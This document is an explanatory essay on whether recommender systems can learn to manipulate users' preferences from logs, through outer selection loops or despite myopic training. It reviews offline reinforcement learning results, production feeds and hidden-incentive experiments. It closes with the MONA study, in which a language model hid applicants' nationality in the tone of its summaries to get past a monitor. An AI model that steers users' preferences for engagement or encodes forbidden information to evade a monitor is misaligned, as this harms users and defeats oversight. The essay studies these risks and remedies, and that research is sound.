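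Always showing article A in the two-article case is stable in this sense, since the data it produces never lead the system to change. It is not optimal, because B would get more clicks. If the loss counts only prediction errors, the politics feed is both stable and optimal, since it makes none. But neither definition includes what is good for the reader, who may have been happier when politics took up a fifth of her reading. A performatively optimal policy could be worse for her than a merely stable one, because one way to reduce prediction errors is to make people more predictable.

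### When differences between users replace exploration

The two-article system got stuck because it treated all readers as identical. Bastani and colleagues proved that a greedy learner choosing between two options doesn't need to explore if its users are varied enough. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan and colleagues studied a setting with any number of options, where learning about one option helps the system judge the others.

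The system describes each option for each user with a list of numbers, such as how much an article is about football and whether the user is a fan. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same unknown weights for everyone. The system can therefore use responses to an all-football article and an all-politics article to estimate the response to an article that is half football and half politics, without showing it to anybody. The variation comes from a small random disturbance in every number, which represents the natural differences between people and between items.

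They measured a learner's losses by its regret, which is the total reward it misses by not always choosing the best option:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\text{best expected reward}_t-\text{expected reward of the choice}_t\right).$$

The regret of a system stuck on A grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*. Under the variety conditions, regret grows much more slowly. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors.

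| Greedy learner | Growth of regret | At a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on a worse option | *T* | 1,000,000 |
| Kannan and colleagues (2018), with small random disturbances | √*T* | 1,000 |
| Raghavan and colleagues, with further assumptions | *T*^(1/3) | 100 |
| Bastani and colleagues, with two options and stronger assumptions about variety | log *T* | 14 |

The constants can matter a great deal. With *d* numbers per option, *K* options and disturbances of typical size ρ, the full bound in the third row is, apart from logarithmic factors,

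$$\frac{d^2K^{2/3}T^{1/3}}{\rho^2}.$$

For ten numbers, ten options and a ρ of 0.1, the upper bound is more than four million for a million users. If the system can lose at most one click per user, the bound guarantees nothing at that scale, though actual losses could be far smaller.

A second theorem compares the greedy learner with any rival on the same problem. Suppose the greedy learner receives data in batches of *Y* users, which is roughly how a company retrains a feed, and that the batches are large enough for the amount of variety. If a rival that is free to explore has regret *R*(*T*), the greedy learner's regret is at most about

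$$Y\times R(T/Y).$$

For example, if the rival's regret is √*T* and each batch has 100 users, the greedy learner's regret is at most about ten times as high. So under these conditions a ban on exploration slows learning but doesn't stop it, and if the reward favours a harmful article, the greedy learner will still learn that it does.

These results depend on a simple relationship between the numbers and the reward. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning can fail when the information about users varies in too few ways. It fails in almost every case if the system can assume only that similar options for similar users get similar responses. A large neural network doesn't quite fit either the simple relationship or this weaker assumption, so we can conclude little about commercial feeds from the theorems.

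Deliberate exploration isn't always better in practice, either. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments, including one where users' tastes changed in response to recommendations. When the recommenders started with little data, exploration improved their predictions across all users and items. But whether people got items they rated more highly depended on the algorithm and the environment. Every recommender also started with a randomly sampled set of ratings, which a company that couldn't experiment might not have.

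### Who bears the cost of exploration?

Raghavan and colleagues use an example about driving directions to show that exploration can make one group worse off because another group is present. There are two bridges into town, and nobody knows which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in 20 can use either.

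The system uses a standard algorithm that assumes each option is as good as the data plausibly allow, so it favours options with little data. The majority produces plenty of data on the top bridge, so the algorithm sends the minority, who can use either bridge, over the bottom one to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, these drivers lose time. If the minority had used the system alone, most of the data would have come from the bottom bridge, and the algorithm would have sent them over the top one. The majority gains nothing from the minority's slower journeys because it can't use the bottom bridge.

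If the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret grows at least in proportion to √*T* when the majority is present, but stays below a constant when the minority is alone. If the bottom bridge is faster, the result reverses and the majority's presence helps. No algorithm can come close to the better outcome in both cases. But the harm in this example is small. Among a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and the gap between the bridges is a thousandth of a unit of reward. Sending all 2,500 the wrong way would reduce total reward by 2.5 units.

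Under the variety conditions described above, this problem almost disappears if the system is greedy. Apart from a factor for the batch size, the minority then does nearly as well as it would under any algorithm, with or without the majority. But the theorem assumes that the variety among users stays constant. On a real feed, much of the system's data about a user is her click history, which depends on what it showed her before. If retraining makes those histories more alike, as it did in simulations by Chaney and colleagues, the feed could gradually lose the variety that lets it learn without exploring.

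## Can a system learn from logs alone to steer users over time?

Unlike a greedy learner, one that plans ahead may steer users now to get more clicks later, as the user-tampering simulation showed. That learner trained by interacting with simulated users. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy from a fixed set of logs, without new interaction with users. If it can learn to steer users from logs that nobody collected as an experiment, a ban on experiments won't prevent steering.

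A system can learn from logs alone to steer users over time, at least in simple cases, even if no user in the logs was steered from start to finish. Its learning algorithm can combine the start of one user's session with the end of another's to learn a policy that nobody has ever run.

### A feed with three slots

A hypothetical news feed shows three items per session, each either a report or an outrage story. Users start each session calm. An outrage story makes a calm user agitated with probability 0.8, and agitated users stay that way for the rest of the session. Reports don't affect mood.

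| User's mood | Chance of clicking a report | Chance of clicking an outrage story |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agitated | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Three reports get an average of 1.5 clicks. A myopic learner would show only reports, because calm users prefer them and reports keep users calm.

To find the best plan, start from the last slot. A calm user should get a report there (0.5 clicks) and an agitated user an outrage story (0.9). In the second slot, an agitated user is therefore worth 1.8 clicks over the rest of the session. A calm user is worth 1.0 if the feed sticks to reports, but slightly more if it tries an outrage story first:

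$$0.3+0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=1.12.$$

So a session that opens with outrage is worth

$$0.3+0.8\times1.8+0.2\times1.12=1.964,$$

while one that opens with a report is worth at most 1.62. The best plan gives up 0.2 clicks in the first slot and ends up with 31% more than the reports earn. It barely depends on knowing anyone's mood, since three outrage stories for everybody would earn 1.956.

Now suppose that 10% of past displays were outrage stories, which an editor inserted without regard to the user. This is natural variation, so the company has run no experiment. Of 10,000 logged sessions, about 1,000 open with outrage, but only 10 show outrage stories throughout. Inverse-propensity weighting of whole sessions would give each of those 10 sessions a weight of 1,000, and their average would typically be off by about 0.2 clicks, nearly half of the plan's advantage over reports.

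Offline reinforcement learning can use much more of the log, because it needs only the separate facts in the calculation above.

| Fact | Approximate number of cases in the log |
|---|---|
| How often calm users click reports | 24,900 |
| How often calm users click outrage stories | 2,800 |
| How often an outrage story agitates a calm user | 1,900 |
| How often agitated users click outrage stories | 230 |

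Even the 230 cases in the last row would usually put the estimate within 0.04 of the true 0.9. The algorithm then combines the facts by working backwards:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a')$$

Here *r̂* is the estimated chance of a click when a user in state *s* gets item *a*, and *P̂* is the estimated chance that the user then moves to state *s′*. The maximum joins the fragments by assigning the first outrage story the value of the best possible continuation, even if nearly all the users who saw that story got reports afterwards.

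The algorithm might learn to agitate users with one outrage story so that they click the next, even if no session in the log contains two. Some users could arrive calm and become agitated after seeing an outrage story. Others could arrive already agitated by something on television and click the one outrage story they get. The algorithm would learn from the first group how outrage affects calm people, and from the second what agitated people click. Deleting every session with repeated outrage from the training data would therefore not reliably stop it from learning the plan.

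Real logs rarely record moods, but the algorithm can use what each person has already seen instead. In the 10,000 sessions, people click the first outrage story they see 30% of the time. About 290 times, an outrage story is shown to someone who has already seen one in the same session, and the click rate is 78%. A learner that tracked only this difference would estimate that three outrage stories earn 0.3 + 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.86 clicks, more than the 1.5 from reports, so it would adopt the plan without representing anybody's mood.

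### When the log hides the plan, or invents one

Coverage is the extent to which the logs contain the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. If the editor never used outrage stories, the logs don't cover them, and what the learner does depends on how it estimates their effects. The simple algorithm that Xiao and colleagues analyse estimates every probability by counting. When it has no cases of an action, it treats that action as leading to no later situation, so it would ignore outrage stories. A neural network might extrapolate from indignant opinion columns and predict that outrage stories would increase its reward.

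A log can also contain many outrage stories without showing how they affect users' later behavior. If the stories only ran in the last slot, 10,000 sessions might include 1,000 of them, all shown to calm people who clicked 30% of the time and then left. The learner would estimate that outrage stories are unpopular. Ten million such sessions would only strengthen that estimate, because none of them records what an agitated user does next.

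More data helps when the right cases are merely rare. If outrage made up 1% of displays instead of 10%, 10,000 sessions would include only two or three cases of an agitated user getting an outrage story. Ten million sessions would include about 2,400 such cases, which is more than enough, even though only about ten of the ten million sessions would consist entirely of outrage. A small news site might never learn the plan from logs like these, but a large platform could.

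Confounding is a different problem, because the log contains the right cases but something other than the feed causes the outcome. Suppose outrage stories have no effect on mood. On days of alarming news, the feed opens with an outrage story, and news alerts on people's phones agitate 80% of users during the session. In the log, outrage is still followed by agitation 80% of the time, so the learner adopts the same plan. On a quiet day nobody becomes agitated, and the plan earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 clicks instead of 1.5. The company loses clicks, and its users get outrage stories they mostly don't want.

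Recording which days had alarming news would help only if the feed sometimes opened with outrage on quiet days, or with a report on alarming ones. Otherwise, the learner can't compare the two openings on the same kind of day. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If an editor ran outrage stories only on sunny holidays, when they annoyed hardly anyone, the log would make those stories look harmless.

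### A recommender that learned to shift preferences from logs

The three-slot feed is simple enough to solve by hand. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues studied preference shifts in a harder setting, with simulated users whose preferences the system never observed directly.

A direction on a circle represented each user's preferences, and another represented each item. An item pointing the same way as the user's preferences scored 1 for engagement, and one pointing the opposite way scored −1. Users started near 130°. At each step the recommender offered a mixture of items, the user picked one, and the user's preferences then tended to move towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users chose more consistently around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

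The log held 10,000 sessions of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues used 7,500 of them to train a neural network to predict each user's next choice from the earlier ones and to infer the preferences behind each choice. They used the rest to check the network. They then trained a recommender by reinforcement learning on users simulated by the network. The recommender did not interact with the original users until the final test.

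The table gives total scores per session. The last two columns score the items people picked against the preferences they had at the start and those they would have developed under random recommendations, rather than the preferences they ended up with.

| Recommender | Trained on | Engagement | Against initial preferences | Against preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Original users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
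| Long-horizon | Original users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon | Model learned from logs | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | Model learned from logs | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The recommender trained only on the logs got more engagement than the myopic one, even though the myopic one had trained by interacting with the original users. It did this by changing what users liked. A score of −1.24 means that, on balance, users were choosing things they would have disliked before.

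Learning from logs made the long-horizon recommender less effective but no safer. It gained only about two-fifths of the extra engagement that it gained by training directly on users, but it moved users further from where they began. Errors in the learned model did not reduce the steering in this case.

A sceptic could fairly object that these logs came from something very like an experiment. In half of the sessions, the logging policy picked at random among 72 kinds of mixture, each concentrated on one direction. In the other half, it offered an even spread of everything 80% of the time and a random mixture otherwise. The policy ignored the user in both halves, although the paper describes one of them as "goal-directed". A company that isn't allowed to randomise would collect logs with more gaps, and the simulation doesn't show how large those gaps can get before the recommender stops learning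 to steer.

Still, the learner here found a steering policy that was not in its data, and no policy in the logs was built to steer anyone. In the Mirror benchmark, by contrast, ranking algorithms learned manipulation from records of a strategy that was already manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues also made two choices that helped the system. They assumed that it knows the formula linking users' preferences to their choices, though its predictions were only slightly worse when the formula was moderately wrong. They also deliberately chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Real users may be harder to influence or model, and they say that capturing how real users change might take much more data, and more diverse data.

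The remedy they propose uses the same logs. During training, the penalised recommender earned reward for engagement under people's current preferences, under their initial preferences and under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, all with equal weight:

$$\hat r_t(u_t)+\hat r_t(u_0)+\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}}).$$

The penalized system had to recommend things that the user would have liked in all three cases, which removes most of the benefit of changing users. Engagement fell by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and the score against initial preferences rose from −1.24 to 5.61. Logs that can be used to train a system to steer users may therefore also be enough to train it to avoid steering them, if the company will accept lower engagement. The penalty is crude, though, because it also discourages changes that users would welcome.

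Engineers would also need to be wary of using the learned model as a safety check. It predicted that the unpenalised recommender would score 1.48 against the preferences that random recommendations produce, but the true score was −1.83. The model did correctly rank the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one. Still, an engineer who saw only the 1.48 might well have approved a recommender that was greatly shifting users' preferences.

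### The sceptic's best theorem

The strongest theoretical support for the sceptic comes from Xiao and colleagues. They considered a learner that must rely on sessions from a logging policy fixed in advance, and proved that the number of sessions it needs can be of the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

*A* is the number of actions available at each step, *S* is the number of states a user can be in, and *H* is the number of steps in a session. The tolerance ε is how far the learned policy's total reward may fall short of the best possible. With ten actions, ten steps, at least eleven states and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives a trillion sessions, which is more than any company could devote to a single tactic.

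The proof uses a kind of combination lock. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each, for example, opens only if someone enters all ten digits in the right order. A random attempt has a one in ten billion chance of success. Someone who can experiment and see how far the lock has advanced needs at most 100 attempts, because she can return to the furthest point she has reached and try up to ten digits for the next dial. A passive log contains only the attempts the logging policy made, and almost all of them go wrong early. The number of states matters because each stage of progress needs its own state, so a system with few states can't contain a long lock.

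Two further results support the sceptic. The problem remains even when the logging policy is already nearly as good as possible, so a company can't avoid it just by starting from a successful feed. The formula also describes the best case, in which the logging policy chose every action equally often. Choosing evenly between two actions would open a ten-step lock once in about 1,000 sessions. If the lock required ten outrage stories in a row and outrage made up 10% of displays, it would open once in ten billion sessions.

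But the theorem describes a worst case, and people probably don't behave much like combination locks. Nineteen outrage stories and a recipe should have nearly the same effect on someone as twenty outrage stories. When an effect builds up gradually, shorter sequences in the log contain evidence of it. In the three-slot feed, the click rate jumps after the first outrage story.

The theorem also doesn't rule out learning from logs when sessions are short or users have few states. Xiao and colleagues say explicitly that such learning is feasible if either the number of steps or the number of states is fixed. The three-slot feed has two moods, so the exponent is 1 and the formula offers no protection. Even a ten-step lock with two actions needs only about 100,000 evenly randomised sessions at an ε of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

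Other theorems, which Xiao and colleagues discuss, start from the coverage of a given log. If *d* is the smallest probability with which the logging policy reaches any relevant combination of state and action, the number of sessions needed is roughly

$$\frac{H^3}{d\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

This looks far more favourable to the learner, because halving the coverage only doubles the data needed. The two results are compatible, since *d* is extremely small in a long combination lock. For a real feed, the data needed depends on how rarely the logs reach the situations that a steering policy would create, which has to be measured.

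The theorem also doesn't fully protect users, because it covers only policies that come within ε of the best possible reward. A learner that finds none of those could still find a lower-earning policy that exploits people. In the three-slot feed, for example, showing two outrage stories followed by a report leaves 96% of users agitated. It earns 1.58 clicks, far fewer than the best plan's 1.964 but more than the 1.5 from showing only reports.

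### Staying close to past behaviour

Engineers who use offline reinforcement learning worry about a more ordinary failure. A learner that searches for the highest estimated reward will often find an action that looks wonderful because a few people happened to respond well to it. Pessimistic methods deal with this by marking down options with little data. A simple version picks the action with the highest value of

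$$\hat Q(s,a)-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where *n* is the number of times the log contains action *a* in state *s*, and *c* sets the degree of caution.

An example is the choice of what to show an agitated user in the last slot, with *c* set to 1. If the log has four cases of agitated users getting outrage stories and the estimate is 0.9, the outrage story's pessimistic score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A report with thousands of cases scores just under 0.5, so the feed shows the report. With the 230 cases in the original log, the outrage story scores 0.83, so the feed shows it instead. Pessimism therefore prevents a harmful tactic only while there is little evidence for it, and large platforms accumulate evidence quickly.

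Pessimism can also preserve harm that is already in the logs. Suppose an earlier version of the feed showed outrage in 90% of slots. About 7,300 of 10,000 sessions then consist entirely of outrage. These sessions average 1.956 clicks, and the penalty for uncertainty is only about 0.01. Suppose also that a series of friendly explainers would average 2.2 clicks but appears in only five sessions. Its penalty is 0.45, which lowers its score to 1.75, so the feed keeps showing outrage, although the explainers would be better for the company and probably for its users.

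Other methods directly penalise a new policy for departing from the old one, with much the same result. This is a sensible precaution if the old policy was harmless, but if it was already steering people, the penalty favours policies that continue to steer them.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the promising results for offline reinforcement learning almost always come from logs of a near-optimal policy with some noise added, a condition that pessimistic methods exploit. They consider such logs unrealistic. But if a platform's feed steered people effectively, with some variation from editors and software updates, its logs would resemble these benchmarks fairly closely. The next version could then learn to steer people more easily than the theory suggests.

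### Systems in use

YouTube provides the best-documented early case. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a system that picked candidates from millions of videos for a separate model to rank. They could not update the policy while it interacted with users, so they trained it on logs from several earlier recommenders, many of which they did not control. The reward covered the 4 to 10 hours after each recommendation, so the policy could learn to affect an evening's viewing but not to plan over months.

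A system that learns from logs without correcting for the policy that produced them will tend to copy that policy. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy favoured the worst ones. Without a correction, the new policy would choose the best item only about 5% of the time, no more often than the worst. When they weighted each case by the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policy's, the system settled on the best item.

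In live tests, this correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos, but it had no clear effect on viewing time. A further adjustment, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. The engineers also capped the weights at about 20, which limits how far the new policy can move from the behaviour in the logs. When they loosened that limit by raising the cap to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

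YouTube's system also learned from experiments, however. Chen and colleagues rejected purely random recommendations because they were likely to be inappropriate, but launched a policy that chose some videos at random from the more promising candidates. Training on the resulting data raised viewing time by 0.07% when 5% of users received such recommendations. The system shows that a large platform can use logs to train for delayed reward. It is unknown whether the system steered users, because the tests measured viewing, not changes in their preferences.

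The full correction multiplies the weights for every later step, which makes the estimates very unstable, so Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current step. With this shortcut, the learner credits each video with the viewing that followed under the *old* policies. In the three-slot feed, such a learner would not find the plan. It would value opening with outrage at 1.36 clicks and opening with a report at 1.46, because the old feed mostly followed outrage with reports.

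But it would learn to show outrage to people who were already agitated. Once the company deployed that policy, the new logs would contain agitated users getting one outrage story after another. If the editor still put outrage stories in 10% of the slots for calm users, the next round of training would produce estimates of about 1.94 clicks for opening with outrage and 1.49 for opening with a report. Two rounds of ordinary retraining would therefore find a plan that the first round missed. YouTube's system, for example, trained continuously on data less than a day old.

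Researchers have more recently tried to plan further ahead in a single round. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Russian company AI VK, trained a music recommender on a large public log. Keeping the weights for several later steps gave higher estimated rewards than keeping one. The reward, added up over a run of recommendations, was one point for a like plus up to a tenth of a point for the share of the track the person heard. The researchers also trained a model of how users respond. Before each recommendation, the system can use that model to simulate what the listener would do next under different choices and pick the one with the best predicted future.

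This is close to what the sceptic says a system can't do without experimenting, except that the system tries its tactics on a simulated listener. But the reported gains are also estimates based on the user model and a reconstruction of the old policy, and the tests did not involve live users. Matveev and colleagues also say that two deployments of reinforcement learning in recommendation, OneRec and OxygenREC, mainly align the recommender with a model that scores items and do not optimise long-term reward. So a company may use reinforcement learning in its feed without training the feed to plan ahead.

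Tencent's system is closer to long-horizon learning in a live feed. In *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used offline reinforcement learning to combine several predictions about each video into the final score that determines what people see. The aim was to satisfy users over a whole session. They report that Tencent fully deployed the system in its news app's short-video channel and in other large recommenders. They combined the offline training with an online exploration policy, partly to relax constraints they considered too strict, and found that this improved results significantly. Tencent therefore had a commercial reason to loosen the caution built into offline methods.

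*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a more recent production system that learns from logs, Meta's software for bidding in advertising auctions. Meta trains the policy conservatively on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are expensive. The learner only tunes the settings of an existing bidding program, and Meta deploys the tuned program without the neural networks used to tune it. According to the survey, companies generally confine reinforcement learning to narrow components like this one and keep the surrounding system in place. A bidding program with a few adjustable settings has much less scope to steer people than a policy that picks every item in a feed.

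## Does rewarding only the immediate response prevent steering?

If steering increases reward only later, a company might prevent it by training its system on immediate responses alone. In the three-slot feed described earlier, an outrage story loses clicks at first and gains them only once the user is agitated, so a myopic learner that could detect a user's mood would never show one to a calm person.

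Rewarding only the immediate response prevents steering in this simple case. It can fail if something outside the learner selects for long-term results, or if the data attribute the effects of earlier actions to a later one.

### Incentives that a learner doesn't act on

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliably myopic training prevents this kind of behaviour. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news feed's inputs are its users, so the shift may be in who uses the feed or in what they click. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes. But a feed that drives away the people it can't predict becomes more accurate only because its task has become easier.

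They use three terms for how far an incentive gets:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- A learner *pursues* it by actually behaving that way.

In the three-slot feed, agitating users earns more clicks over a session, so the learner has an incentive to do it. Myopic training hides this incentive because it rewards only the immediate response. Long-horizon training reveals it, but a learner with very few sessions to learn from might still not pursue it.

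The practical worry is that harmful incentives can stay hidden. Engineers who see a feed behaving well may not know that this depends entirely on a detail of the training method, and they may change that detail without touching the reward.

### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of this, based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its choice in the previous round.

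| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous round, defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the present round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Constant defection earns −0.5 a round, and constant cooperation earns 0. Despite its name, "cooperating" represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to create a better situation later, as the feed does when it opens with outrage. A properly myopic learner defects, so a learner fails the test if it cooperates more than half the time.

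Each learner's policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting, and a standard algorithm adjusted the number using only the current round's reward. Almost all of these learners passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it ranked the learners by their reward in the most recent round, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and made small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying, although each one still trained on immediate reward alone.

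An example with five learners shows how this can happen even if the copying takes place after every round. At first all five cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so a copy of it replaces one of the others. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector gets −0.5. A round later both defectors get −0.5 while the three cooperators still get 0, so copies of the cooperators start to replace the defectors. Within a few more rounds all five are cooperating again. This happens without any learner planning it, because the copying favours learners whose earlier choices left them in a good position.

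An outer loop can also favour cooperation just by counting reward over more rounds. Some cooperation appeared when an algorithm that maximised total reward over several rounds replaced the copying, but none appeared when that algorithm counted only one round.

They got similar results in a prediction task with two numbers that both average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary learners predicted zero, while population-based training often led to the less accurate prediction above 0.5.

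### When a myopic learner misreads its own history

Cooperation sometimes appeared without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so the algorithm ignored future rewards. It acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher average reward so far. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in 80–90% of rounds.

This happens because the learner's present choice is correlated with its previous one. The learner can't observe its previous choice, so each average mixes rewards from both rows of the payoff table. The following counts for 1,000 rounds are invented, but they produce the averages the researchers reported for the failed runs.

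| Present choice | Rounds after cooperating | Rounds after defecting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (860 rounds) | 800, earning 0 each | 60, earning −1 each | −0.07 |
| Defect (140 rounds) | 60, earning 0.5 each | 80, earning −0.5 each | −0.07 |

Defecting would have earned 0.5 more in each of the 860 cooperative rounds, yet the two actions look equally good. The previous choice, which is unrecorded, confounds the comparison because 93% of the cooperative rounds followed cooperation, versus 43% of the defecting rounds.

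The pattern can sustain itself. While the learner mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections tend to earn 0.5, which raises the average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner defects several times in a row. Every defection after the first earns −0.5, which lowers the average until the learner returns to cooperating. The correlation persists because the defections come in runs.

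The amount of exploration should matter a great deal. If the learner always acted at random, its previous choice would be unrelated to its present one. Its average reward would then be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and it would correctly learn that defecting is better. If it never acted at random and happened to start by cooperating, it could get a reward of 0 indefinitely without learning that a single defection gives a higher reward. Krueger and colleagues kept exploration at 10% throughout, so their results don't show at what level of exploration the failures stop.

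Their appendix also shows that the failure depends on the starting conditions. It occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers started the learner with a made-up record of defecting and receiving a reward of −0.5, and set its previous choice to "cooperate". Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. When the failure did occur, however, it was still present after 50,000 rounds.

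The same mistake could affect a feed that learns from logs. Suppose the three-slot feed doesn't record mood or what a user has already seen. An editor has been running outrage stories all day on some days and reports all day on others. In the logs, people click 65% of outrage stories and 50% of reports, because most of the outrage stories went to people already agitated by earlier ones. A myopic learner that compared these rates would show only outrage stories. If the editor had instead placed outrage stories at random in 10% of the slots, people would have clicked only about 35% of them, and the same learner would have chosen reports.

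So a ban on random tests could make a myopic learner *more* likely to steer people. In this example, logging what each user had already seen would also solve the problem, because the learner could then infer that a first outrage story does worse than a report.

### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a reader would click. Whenever the feed showed a reader an article at the top, readers of that type became more interested in its topic. The more the top article interested readers, the more often they used the service.

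The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, in 20 trials, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With this method, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience.

Greater accuracy alone might make a recommender shift people more, so the researchers also compared equally accurate recommenders. Copying was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the newly revealed incentive. If so, a safety test on a weak model could miss the problem.

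In the simulation, showing an article always increases interest in its topic, so some shift occurs even without copying. The simulation therefore shows that selection can make a shift larger, but not how much real readers change. The results held only when the reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

### Rotating learners between environments

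The remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose is to keep moving learners between separate copies of the environment. With *N* learners and *N* copies, learner *i* spends round *t* in copy

$$j=(i+t)\bmod N.$$

A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner there. This lowers its score relative to its rival's, so it is no longer more likely to be copied.

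In the prisoner's dilemma test, rotation reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary myopic learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

Rotating recommenders among copies of the audience did not work in the news simulation. With population-based training, rotation made no significant difference to how far or how fast readers shifted. Without population-based training, it mostly interfered with learning. The researchers attribute this to the copies growing apart, so that a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Farquhar and colleagues later had more success with path-specific objectives in the same simulation.

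A platform could try rotation by giving each version of its feed a different random group of users every day. Users agitated by one version on Monday would then see a competing version on Tuesday. But the company would struggle to tell which version kept people coming back over a month, which is often what it wants to know.

### Engineers as the outer loop

Comparing versions of a product can have the same effect as population-based training. Suppose a company trains several myopic feeds, gives each to a random group of users for a month, and keeps the one whose users return most often. Each feed learned only from immediate clicks, but the company's choice depends on how the feeds affected users over the whole month. If one feed happens to agitate people, and agitated people return more often, the company will keep that feed even if it doesn't know why its users returned.

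In the three-slot feed, for example, a version that shows only outrage, perhaps because of the misleading logs described above, earns about 30% more clicks per session than one that shows only reports. An A/B test that counted clicks over whole sessions would favour outrage, and would usually need only a few hundred sessions in each group to detect the difference.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that retraining and tuning might push short-term systems towards long-term manipulation in this way. This is still a conjecture about real platforms, but the outer loop does exist, and at YouTube it is now partly automatic.

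*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a recommender's code, including its reward. One agent screens the proposals using logs and easily computed measures of quality. Another picks the best for live A/B tests, ends the unpromising tests, and records the results to guide later proposals. People supply the initial research idea and review the final figures. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for human engineers.

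Most of the successful changes raised the main measure for one part of YouTube by 0.1–0.2%, and one raised the measure for another part by 1.1%. In one case, engineers had spent months failing to find a combination of four reward settings that worked. The system then tuned those settings in two weeks, guided only by live results. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three other recent projects that use language models to improve recommenders in a similar cycle, which suggests that the practice is spreading.

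None of this shows that the loop selects for steering. YouTube's ranking model is already trained for long-term reward, so it isn't an example of an outer loop making a myopic model pursue long-term reward. Wang and colleagues report business measures, which could have risen because people got better recommendations, but not whether users' preferences changed.

The effect may also be weak at many companies. Selection can favour steering only if the versions differ in how much they steer people, and the failures in the prisoner's dilemma test were most common with large populations and frequent copying. A firm that compares three versions a month has neither. A firm that runs a hundred experiments a week comes closer to those conditions, though most of its experiments may have little to do with steering.

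A ban on A/B tests would weaken this outer loop but not remove it. A company could still compare this month's feed with last month's and keep the better one. Chatbot companies also choose between versions, as OpenAI did when it released an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### What counts as an immediate reward?

Even without an outer loop, myopic training works only if the immediate reward leaves out later effects. In an example from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality.

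With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write more negative summaries of applicants of some nationalities and then to use the tone to decide. When the researchers rewarded each step separately, the reward for the summary no longer depended on the later decision. The model stopped passing on nationality and scored about as well as possible without that information.

They then kept the training myopic but changed how they scored the summaries. A frozen copy of a decision-making model completed each application, and the summary's reward depended on whether the decision was right. The summarizing model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. Its reward still came immediately after the summary, but now depended on a later outcome.

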